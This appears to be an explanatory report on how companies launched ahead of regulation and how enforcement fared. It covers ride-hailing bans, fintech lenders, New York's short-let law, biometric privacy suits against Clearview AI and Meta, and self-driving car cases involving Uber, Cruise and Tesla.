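Paik and colleagues tested whether a mayor with little political competition was more likely to impose a ban. Such a mayor has less to fear from disappointed riders and has had more time to form ties with local taxi companies. They measured competition by the number of terms the mayor had won. In a typical city, each extra term raised the chance of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points. They also matched cities whose mayors had won at least three terms with similar cities whose mayors had won one or two. The long-serving mayors were 19 points more likely to impose a ban, though the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 40.

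The pattern was weaker in large cities and in cities with high unemployment. Under a four-term mayor, the predicted chance of a ban was 46% in a smaller city and 11% in a larger one. Paik and colleagues suggest that a large city has more people who can organise riders or rebut the taxi industry's arguments. A mayor also has more reason to welcome new work for drivers when unemployment is high.

The number of terms is a rough measure of competition, because a mayor may win four elections by doing the job well. The study also counts a city as having banned ride-hailing if a company left in protest at new rules, which makes the company's own decision part of the measure. Leaving those cities out barely changed the results. More seriously, the study covers only each city's initial response. Some bans were temporary, and state laws later overrode many local rules.

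According to Paik and colleagues' interviews and archival data, Lyft often left a city when ordered to, while Uber more often stayed, partly because it could afford appeals that gained it time. Uber later held about 70% of the American market and Lyft about 20%. Defiance may have contributed to that lead, but Uber also had more money, and the study does not separate the two effects.

### Separating lighter rules from better technology

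When a company grows quickly while avoiding rules that bind its rivals, the growth may come from the lighter rules, a better product or both. A study of American mortgages shows how to tell these causes apart. It examines shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so escape much of the regulation that applies to banks. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, with especially fast growth among "fintech" lenders, which take applications online.

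Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, compared three kinds of lender:

| Lender | Regulation | How most customers apply |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional bank | Heavy | Conventionally |
| Conventional shadow bank | Light | Conventionally |
| Fintech shadow bank | Light | Online |

Banks and conventional shadow banks differ mainly in regulation. Conventional and fintech shadow banks face similar regulation and differ mainly in technology. The study used these differences in four steps:

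1. It identified four ways in which regulation became more burdensome for banks, including higher capital requirements (rules on how much of their own money banks must use) and more lawsuits over mortgages.
2. It compared places where these changes hit local banks hard with places where they did not, before and after each change. Banks retreated more in the hard-hit places, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Better technology alone would not explain that pattern, because online lenders could serve both kinds of place.
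3. It compared fintech lenders with other shadow banks. Borrowers who were likely to value convenience paid fintech lenders higher interest rates, which suggests that these lenders were offering something better and not just something cheaper.
4. It built a model of how borrowers choose between lenders and fitted it to the market. The model could then estimate how much shadow banks would have grown if only regulation had changed, or only technology.

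Buchak and colleagues attributed roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. In an earlier draft (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017), the shares were 55% and 35%. These estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the finding that banks retreated where regulation tightened.

Government support also complicates the split. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the mortgage market. In a later paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions to the market in which lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. Without a buyer for their loans, fintech lenders might therefore have grown much less, even with lighter rules and good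 software.

In *Fintech and shadow banks* (2017), a commentary on the study, the economist John Cochrane argues that the rules may still be worth keeping even if regulation drove most of the growth. Banks face strict rules because they fund loans with deposits, which customers can withdraw in a panic. The financial system may be safer if mortgages move to lenders without deposits. Shadow banks also used differences between rules lawfully, so the study measures the value of regulatory arbitrage, not of breaking the law.

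Nobody has made an equally clean comparison for ride-hailing, but Uber's services offer a hint. Its original limousine service and UberX used the same app, yet Uber grew rapidly only after it added UberX, whose drivers needed no professional licence. This suggests the app alone was not enough, although the comparison mixes the effect of licensing with that of a cheaper kind of car, since limousines cost more than taxis and UberX cost less. A better test would compare UberX with licensed taxis that passengers could book through an equally good app. For AI music generators, the equivalent would compare two equally capable products, only one of them trained on licensed songs.

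### What riders gained and taxi owners lost

The most widely cited estimate of riders' gains comes from Cohen and colleagues (2016), who used Uber's surge-pricing records. Uber raises fares when demand is high, so they could infer how much people valued a ride from how many still accepted one at each price. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall 2026) reports their finding that riders gained $1.60 in consumer surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Riders' surplus totaled about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

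Paik and colleagues report that riders' gain was about twice what drivers received and six times Uber's own revenue from the service. Part of that gain came from Uber's investors, whose money was subsidising the rides. Paik and colleagues warn that a company has less reason to be generous once it dominates a market.

Ride-hailing also drew new people into driving for hire. Conversable Economist's *The creation of ride sharing and the creativity of markets* (2024) summarises research by Abraham and colleagues, who found that the new drivers were more likely to be young, female, white and born in the United States, and to combine driving with a waged or salaried job. Many of the new jobs therefore went to people other than the existing taxi drivers, who bore much of the new competition.

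The clearest losers were owners of taxi medallions, the limited and tradable permits that some cities require for each cab. Most American cities have no active market in medallions, so the best evidence comes from a few places, chiefly New York, Chicago and Boston. Medallion prices levelled off soon after Uber arrived and then collapsed. Sales also fell sharply, often before prices did. Recorded prices may understate the early losses because they leave out owners who could not find a buyer.

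The timing strongly suggests that ride-hailing caused the fall in medallion prices, although a comparison of prices before and after cannot rule out other causes, such as more cautious lending. Society lost less than the owners did. Medallions were valuable partly because the city limited competition, and some of what owners lost went to passengers as lower fares and shorter waits. But owners who had bought at the old price had followed the city's rules and paid for a protection that the city then failed to enforce.

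### Traffic deaths and congestion

Ride-hailing might reduce road deaths by giving drinkers another way home, or increase them by putting more cars on the road. An early study by Greenwood and Wattal found fewer alcohol-related road deaths in California after UberX arrived. They estimated that full nationwide coverage would save about 500 lives and $1.3 billion a year. A newer study found no effect on drunk-driving deaths. In its coverage of that study, Jefferson Public Radio (2016) reported that Uber had publicised the earlier one, which covered one state and did not account for changes such as new drink-driving laws.

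Many of these studies treat a city as having ride-hailing from the day the service launches, even if hardly anyone uses it at first. Anderson and Davis (2023) instead matched a federal record of every fatal crash with Uber's monthly data on how busy the service was in each neighbourhood, and found that ride-hailing reduced traffic deaths by 5.2% in the areas where it operated. Hall regards their detailed data as an improvement on earlier work. Yet a 2026 meta-analysis by Cairncross and colleagues, which Hall also reviews, found average effects close to zero on deaths, congestion and public transport use across the published studies.

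An average near zero could conceal benefits in some cities and harm in others, or it could result from weak methods. *Vancouver and Uber* found that the estimated effects could change in size and direction depending on which cities the researchers compared with Vancouver. Hall adds that a common statistical method can mislead when a service reaches places at different times and its effects change as it grows. Anderson and Davis's result is good evidence that ride-hailing can save lives, but these problems with the methods mean the benefit is not yet settled.

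*Do ride hailing services worsen freeway congestion* found that Uber's arrival reduced weekday freeway congestion in the average California county between 2009 and 2015, but that congestion rose during the evening rush hour and in the most populous counties. An average that weights every county equally can therefore show an improvement even if most drivers are worse off.

### Would riders have gained as much under earlier regulation?

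None of these studies compares Uber with a similar service that waited for permission, so none can directly show what difference launching without permission made. The legalisation studies cover only the period after a launch, and the estimate of consumer surplus measures what UberX was worth to riders compared with the other transport available in 2015. If cities had allowed more taxis and taxi companies had built better apps, riders would have gained less from UberX but might have been just as well off overall.

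CLEAR's *Research*, a summary for professional regulators, describes a study of Uber drivers in New York City, New Jersey and Houston. Uber operated with licensed drivers in New York and, for a time, in Houston, which is some evidence that a regulated version of the service could have worked. But licensing did not clearly improve the service. After Houston relaxed its rules, new drivers received similar passenger ratings and drove much like those who already had licences.

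Ratings and driving data are poor measures of rare but serious harm. Wen and colleagues cite 102 alleged assaults and 395 alleged incidents of sexual harassment involving Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Without comparable figures for taxis, these counts do not show whether licensing would have prevented any of the alleged incidents.

The cost of earlier regulation would have depended on its form. If prior approval had kept a service of UberX's 2015 size off the road for a year, riders would have lost up to $6.8 billion. Fingerprint checks would probably have cost them much less, because a city could have required the checks without keeping the whole service off the road. Uber objected to these checks more than to almost any other rule, because results took four to eight weeks, while its own background checks took two to four days. A wait that long would have slowed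 recruitment and discouraged some part-time drivers.

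## Before-and-after evidence on registration, private lawsuits and fines

Short-term rentals in New York City are a better test of enforcement alone than ride-hailing, because the city went from fining hosts to making websites block their bookings while the limits on short lets stayed much the same. Ride-hailing is a poor test because governments usually changed the rules and how strictly they applied them at about the same time. Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people from photographs, allows a different comparison, because it faced private lawsuits in Illinois and official fines in Europe over the same product.

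### New York City: from fining hosts to blocking bookings

New York has restricted short lets since the late 1960s. People may let a home for less than 30 days only if they stay there too and have no more than two guests. For years, officials enforced this against hosts, one home at a time. According to Skift, Airbnb kept its listing policies unchanged after a 2011 state law banned most short lets in apartment buildings. Hosts risked fines, but they did not have to register, so the city had no list of legal hosts to compare with Airbnb's listings.

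In October 2016 New York State introduced fines of up to $7,500 for hosts who advertised illegal lets. Airbnb sued because it worried that officials might apply the law to websites too. It settled that December, when the city agreed to pursue only individual violators, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbnb, New York City Settle Rental Law Lawsuit* (2016). The settlement left Airbnb with no penalty to fear under that law, and illegal letting remained common. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* estimates that by 2018 hosts were illegally using as many as 18,000 permanent homes as short lets.

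New York City passed Local Law 18 in 2022 and has enforced it since September 2023. The law requires hosts to register with the Office of Special Enforcement and platforms to verify each registration before processing a booking. In *NYC Airbnb's Ban*, Hudson gives the maximum penalties as $5,000 for an unregistered host and $1,500 for a platform that processes an unverified transaction.

The fine for platforms is smaller than the fine for hosts, but a platform handles far more bookings. If a platform processed two unverified bookings a month for each of 10,000 illegal listings, it could owe $30 million a month at the maximum rate. Three months of such fines would exceed Airbnb's yearly revenue from the city, which was $85 million according to Gothamist's *Judge tosses Airbnb’s attempt to block NYC’s strict new rental rules*. Airbnb told Skift that it had not received a penalty under the law,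 which suggests that the threat of fines was enough to make it comply.

Airbnb and three hosts challenged the new rules, and Judge Arlene Bluth dismissed both cases in August 2023. Airbnb argued, among other things, that the rules broke its 2016 and 2020 settlements with the city, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). The city's promise not to enforce an earlier law against Airbnb did not protect the company from the new rules.

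Airbnb called Local Law 18 a "de facto ban", while the city says it prevents only lets that were already illegal. Bluth's ruling in the hosts' case, *Arora v New York City Mayor's Off. of Special Enforcement* (New York County Supreme Court, 2023), partly supports the city, because she found that the disputed requirement for hosts and guests to share a household came from the existing housing code. The law did add some limits. It excludes rent-regulated homes and lets landlords block short lets in their buildings, which more than 14,000 owners and managers have done. But stronger enforcement of old rules probably explains most of the later fall in listings.

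### How far listings fell, and where they went

*What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, in the newsletter datastream, reports that listings in New York City fell from almost 13,000 to about 1,600, or 88%. Airbnb's figures, published by Hospitality Net, show a fall from about 17,000 to 1,400 outside Manhattan alone, or 92%. The two starting figures must count different listings, but the percentages are close. By September 2026 the city had over 3,500 registered hosts.

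Many hosts stayed on Airbnb and switched to longer rentals, which do not require registration. In March 2024 the site had fewer than 5,000 short-term rentals in the city and more than 34,000 for stays of at least 30 days, according to The Bergen Record (2024). Moneywise reports that the site had more than 38,000 listings in early 2023. If both counts cover every kind of listing, the total barely changed. Some of those homes were already available only for long stays, so the figures do not show how many hosts switched.

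Some travellers went to New Jersey instead. Skift's *Airbnb Defacto Ban in NYC Spurs 'Staggering' Gains in New Jersey* (2024) cites data showing that demand for short lets in December 2023 fell 46.1% in New York and rose 53.7% in Jersey City and Newark. New Jersey's market is much smaller, so its growth could have replaced only part of the lost demand. Hosts may also have moved to smaller websites or taken bookings privately. Counts of Airbnb listings miss those lets, so they may overstate the fall in illegal letting.

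A study of Chicago supports the view that the platforms' role mattered most. Chicago allowed short lets but required registration and imposed a tax. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024), in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, compared it with three other cities and found that its Airbnb listings fell 16.4% in the two years after the ordinance. The effect was statistically significant only after platforms began sending the city detailed data, so the study could detect little effect from registration alone. Similarly, San Francisco's listings fell by about half only once the city could fine the websites.

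A platform can automatically block thousands of illegal lets, while an official who fines one host stops one at most. The director of New York's enforcement office says the law has made the problem small enough for direct enforcement to handle. The office now issues two-thirds of its summonses for illegal lets to companies that own the properties. In the year to June 2026 it also revoked 17 registrations because hosts had made false statements.

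### What happened to rents

The evidence that Local Law 18 reduced short lets is much clearer than the evidence that it reduced rents. Datastream compared the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group (a difference-in-differences analysis). It estimated that the law saved each renter about $52 a year, but the margin of error ran from an extra cost of $71 to a saving of $175, so the result is consistent with no effect.

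A small effect would not be surprising. *The economic impacts of shortterm rentals and regulations* (Hidalgo and Velázquez, 2026) reviews a Berlin study in which each commercial short-term listing displaced 0.23 to 0.37 long-term rentals. At that rate, closing 18,000 illegal lets in New York would return about 4,100 to 6,700 homes to a city that has more than 3.5 million homes. The benefit might be larger in the neighbourhoods with the most tourists. The review reports that Airbnb raised rents in Barcelona by around 2% on average, but by 7% in the areas with the most listings.

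Airbnb points out that New York City's rents kept rising after the law took effect. They were 2.4% higher in July 2024 than a year earlier, while rents nationally fell 0.8%, according to PhocusWire's *Airbnb year after New York City short term rental regulations*. This does not show that the law failed, because rents there might have risen faster without it.

The law may have helped hotels more than renters. A study by Marsella, Wagner and colleagues found that hotel prices rose by up to $19 a night, bringing the industry an extra $2.9 billion in 18 months, according to Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025). Hotels outspent Airbnb on lobbying by 20 to 1 in 2023. But two other city policies would have raised hotel prices even if Airbnb had kept all its listings. The city was renting hotel rooms to house asylum seekers and homeless people, according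 to Reason (2025). From late 2021 developers also needed a special permit to build a hotel, and none applied in the first year, according to City Journal.

### Illinois: the right to sue over face data

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as fingerprints or the geometry of a face. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees and an injunction. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. That made many more lawsuits worthwhile, because few people could prove that a face scan had harmed them. Most other states leave enforcement to officials, under a biometric law or a more general one.

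Facebook's experience allows a rough comparison between private lawsuits and enforcement by a state attorney general. The company analysed the faces in users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face data. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general filed the first case under the law in February 2022, against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

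Texas recovered about as much per resident through official enforcement as Illinois users did through their private lawsuit, roughly $50 in each state. But Texas sued seven years after the Illinois users did, and only after Meta had announced the end of the practice. The right to sue mattered because people in Illinois did not have to wait for an official to act. The Illinois case does not fully explain the shutdown, though. Meta was also subject to a 2019 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, and it cited public concern about facial recognition and the lack of clear rules.

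In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law each time it scans someone without consent. The hamburger chain White Castle, which had scanned its workers' fingerprints, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion in damages. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award against a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. For a worker whose employer had negligently scanned her finger twice a day for 250 days, the amendment reduced the possible claim from $500,000 to $1,000.

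The amendment helps employers with a few hundred workers much more than it helps a popular app. A company that scans a million Illinois users once each could still owe $1 billion. The legislature also kept the right to sue, so a company can still be sued even if officials are too busy to act.

### Clearview AI: a company that could not pay

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and converts each face into measurements. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, often with a name. Clearview's early customers included private companies. *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, and lawsuits soon followed.

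One of the lawsuits against Clearview, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), ended in a settlement in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Since then, if not earlier, Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Seventh Circuit, 2026). The settlement's injunction closed a large market to Clearview without requiring a cash payment. Bad publicity may already have been pushing the company away from private customers, and the injunction did not stop it from collecting photographs or selling searches to the police.

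A separate class action combined claims from across the country and sought money. If only a tenth of Illinois's residents had won $1,000 each, Clearview would have owed nearly $1.3 billion, more than five times the $225 million that the claimants' lawyers thought it was worth in January 2024. The mediator, a retired judge, said that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

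The lawyers therefore negotiated a claim on 23% of the company, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. Claimants would receive money if Clearview went public, merged or was acquired, or if a court-appointed official sold their stake. Until the end of September 2027, the official could instead demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a new way to recover damages from companies that have little cash.

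A coalition of states objected that Clearview's settlement did not stop the company from using people's faces, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Two class members complained that the settlement tied their compensation to the growth of the practice they wanted to stop. Going to trial would probably have been worse for the claimants, who might have won and then collected almost nothing from a bankrupt company.

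If founders create a whole company by breaking a rule, a penalty of 23% of the company leaves them with 77% of what they gained, even if they are certain to incur it. Such a penalty can deter them only if it comes with something else, such as an injunction.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit overturned the settlement's approval for a different reason. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get the smallest stake. The deal gave ten shares to each Illinois resident in the class, five to each resident of California, New York or Virginia, and one to everyone else. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying claimants through a stake in the company or with leaving out an injunction, so the parties could propose a similar deal. More than six years after the first lawsuits, the class had received nothing.

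### European fines that companies appeal

National regulators enforce the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Google, Meta and several other large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By April 2026 it had announced €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to a table in the commission's *Fines*.

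Most of the gap is due to Irish law. A fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect it during an appeal. Large companies nearly always appeal, while banks, charities and public bodies have mostly paid.

| Organisation | Date of decision | Fine | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | August 2021 | €225 million | Under appeal |
| Slane Credit Union | January 2022 | €5,000 | Collected |
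| Facebook | March 2022 | €17 million | Collected |
| Instagram | September 2022 | €405 million | Under appeal |
| Bank of Ireland | February 2023 | €750,000 | Collected |
| Meta | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal |
| TikTok | April 2025 | €530 million | Under appeal |

Of the twelve fines above €1 million, the regulator had collected only Facebook's €17 million, about 85% of all the money it had received. WhatsApp's appeal had lasted more than four and a half years. The total collected had barely changed since October 2024, when it was €19.9 million out of €3.26 billion in fines, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024).

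The investigations are slow too. In September 2026 the regulator fined Google €403 million for mishandling location data between 2018 and February 2020, after a six-year inquiry, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). Google said it had since changed the policies. If it appeals for five years, the fine carries no interest and Google could earn 5% a year on the money, the delay would reduce the real cost by about a fifth but still leave about €316 million.

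These fines are late but may still be paid. Google and Meta have offices and assets in Ireland, so the state can collect whatever survives the appeals. Some of the delay may also be temporary, because the GDPR is fairly new and courts are still settling what it means. The low collection rate is therefore good evidence that companies can delay paying European fines, but much weaker evidence that they can avoid paying them.

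### European fines that Clearview ignores

Clearview has no offices or assets in the European Union. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have imposed roughly €100 million in penalties on it and ordered it to delete Europeans' data. The Greek newsroom Solomon reported in *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) that, by April 2025, Clearview had paid nothing and had apparently deleted little or none of the data. The Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview did not appeal these decisions.

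Greece tried to deliver its decision to Clearview through the Greek consulate in New York, but no one from the company came to collect it. No treaty obliges American authorities to collect such fines. France added a further penalty in 2023 because the first was still unpaid, according to Fortune (2024), but this did not make the fines any easier to collect. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had chosen the maximum fine to publicly shame the company and did not expect to receive the money.

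Clearview argues that EU law does not cover a company without premises or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive said that it could not delete French residents' data, because a photograph does not reveal a person's nationality. Yet the company runs an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. The Seventh Circuit noted that Clearview had extended the programme to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it. An opt-out protects only people who ask, so it is much less than European regulators ordered, but it shows that Clearview could change its business when an American court or legislature required it.

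The comparison is imperfect because the Illinois settlement required less of Clearview than the European orders did, but the main difference seems to be whether the authority could compel the company to comply. A treaty on collecting fines might not have solved the problem either, because if Clearview could not pay American claimants tens of millions of dollars, it could not have paid European regulators €100 million.

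Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). One question was whether British law covers a foreign company when it processes British people's data for foreign police forces. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026), which would make the order a greater threat to it than the fine.

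Other European authorities are turning to people they can reach. The Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview risks substantial penalties, and is investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. Noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The managers could face prison if prosecutors take up the case and win, particularly if the managers travel to Europe. Italy's regulator wants the US Federal Trade Commission to help notify the company officially, after which an American judge might enforce the fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

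Like Local Law 18, the Dutch warning puts pressure on a party whose cooperation the business needs. Its effect is hard to measure because Clearview never fully launched in Europe and has recently concentrated on American government contracts, so it might have had few Dutch customers anyway. The warning also cannot do as much as New York's law did. A platform can stop an illegal short let by refusing the booking, but even without Dutch customers, Clearview can keep Dutch people's faces in its database and sell searches elsewhere.

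## AI products released ahead of permission: cars, companions and medicine

European regulators could not stop Clearview because it had no assets in Europe for them to seize. Rules are easier to enforce against most AI products, but how soon officials can act depends on the kind of rule. Some American states require a permit to test a self-driving car, and every state requires cars to be registered. The first companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, needed no permission to launch, so the people they harmed had to sue afterwards. Health software falls in between, because whether it needs federal approval depends largely on how the company describes it.

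| Product | Rule in question | What the company was counting on | How soon somebody acted | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving cars, California | Permit for testing | A car with a person at the wheel would not count as autonomous | The same day, with the cars off the road in a week | No known injuries there, one death later in Arizona |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | Permits, which it held | Nothing at launch | 22 days after a serious crash | A pedestrian |
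| Tesla's driver assistance | Permits for autonomous cars, and advertising law | A supervising driver would keep it outside the permit rules | Eight years to a large recall, ten to a ruling on its marketing | Drivers, passengers and bystanders |
| Character.AI's companion chatbot | Product liability, consumer law and children's privacy law | No permit was needed, and courts had not decided who was liable | Two years to the first lawsuit over a death | Minors and their families, according to the lawsuits |
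| Whoop's blood pressure estimates | Approval of medical devices | A "wellness" product would need no approval | About two months | Users, if a reading misled them |
| Nolla's AI prescriber, Utah | Licensing of prescribers | Nothing, because it asked first | Before launch | None known |

### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee in the driver's seat. California had required a permit for such tests since 2014. On the day of the launch, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to stop, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016), but Uber continued.

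Uber argued that it did not need a permit because California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and its cars still needed a person, KQED reported. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, added that the DMV did not require a permit for Tesla's Autopilot, which also steered a car under a driver's supervision.

That was a possible reading of the definition, but Uber had good reason to doubt that it would prevail. Twenty other companies had taken out permits, many of them for cars with a driver on board. Uber also advertised the rides as self-driving while telling the DMV that the cars were not autonomous. In *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog called the company's defiance "puzzling" because the permit cost only $150. But the fee was a smaller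 burden than the reporting requirements. Permit holders had to report their crashes and tell the state every year how often a driver had to take over from the software.

A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reported that it did so because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. Uber had no testing permit for the DMV to revoke, but the cars could not legally use public roads without registration. Uber withdrew them at once, and the DMV invited it to apply for the permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016).

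The cars' failures that week also showed why the state wanted reports. On the first day, one drove through a red light. Uber blamed the employee at the wheel, but The New York Times reported two months later that, according to internal documents, the software was at fault. The way the cars turned right across cycle lanes also endangered cyclists. Uber told its staff to take the wheel for those turns while engineers worked on the problem, and kept carrying passengers, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016).

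### The move to Arizona and the death in Tempe

Uber had warned that it might take its cars to a friendlier state. The day after the cars lost their registrations, it loaded them onto a lorry for Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, promised "open arms and wide open roads". Arizona required no special permit, so the company had moved from defying a rule to regulatory arbitrage. In March 2017 it also obtained California's permit.

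On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also switched off the emergency braking built in by the car's maker, Volvo, while its own software was driving, and had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

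The employee in the car was watching a television programme on a phone. The board named that inattention as the main cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing causes. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Uber had already stopped all its tests. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal sentence in the case.

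The evidence that California's permit would have saved Herzberg's life is weak. Uber had held the permit for a year by the time of the crash. California's rules for cars with a driver on board required training, insurance and reports, but did not require anyone to check whether the software could recognise a person crossing in the dark. Officials can revoke a permit of that kind, but it would have prevented this death only if the reports had alarmed them in time.

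### Cruise: a company that had permission

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through the permit process that Uber had refused to follow. It obtained a series of permits, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour with nobody in the driver's seat.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her another 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to The Drive's account of a DMV letter. She survived with severe injuries. The DMV said that the video Cruise first provided ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

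On 24 October, the California DMV announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it was suspending Cruise's permits "effective immediately". Its rules let it do so without going to court first whenever it found an unreasonable risk to the public. California could halt Cruise only within the state, but Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that two days later the company grounded its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to "earn public trust".

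Cruise replied that it had shared the video promptly. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, had internet trouble, and then failed to mention the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. Cruise's misconduct was therefore closer to concealment after the crash, and its launch was not a bet on weak enforcement.

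Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $500,000 to settle the criminal case, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. That was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Losing the permits had kept Cruise from earning money for a year while its main rival, Waymo, expanded, and that surely mattered more than the fines.

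### Tesla: who counts as the driver

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and remain responsible. From level 3 up, the system drives for at least part of the journey. Tesla has told California's regulators that its most advanced driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving, is a level 2 system. Under that classification, Tesla needs no permit to release it to customers and does not have to file the reports that Waymo files.

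The classification is probably correct in law, because Tesla instructs drivers to supervise the car at all times. That makes Tesla's approach closer to regulatory arbitrage than to a bet on weak enforcement. The name is a weakness, however, because a customer who pays for "Full Self-Driving" may reasonably expect the car to drive itself, and may stop watching the road. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a three-year investigation of the simpler Autopilot system, which found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, eight years after Autopilot came out.

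California's DMV challenged Tesla's marketing rather than the classification, accusing the company of false advertising in 2022. An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to change its wording instead. Tesla responded that no customer had come forward to complain. It nevertheless stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing after ten years, so the DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026.

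Federal officials are scrutinizing what the software does more closely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The investigation began with 58 reports of cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina. The agency can demand a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety.

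More deaths have followed. In June 2026 NHTSA began examining a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies he was using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*. In New Jersey a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's own data recorded the system as engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes with the system engaged in November.

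A record that the system was engaged does not prove that it caused the crash, and a death count means little without the number of miles driven. The federal records that might help settle the question are heavily redacted. The level 2 classification benefits Tesla in practice because, although the company must report serious crashes to NHTSA, the public learns much less about them than it would under California's permit rules.

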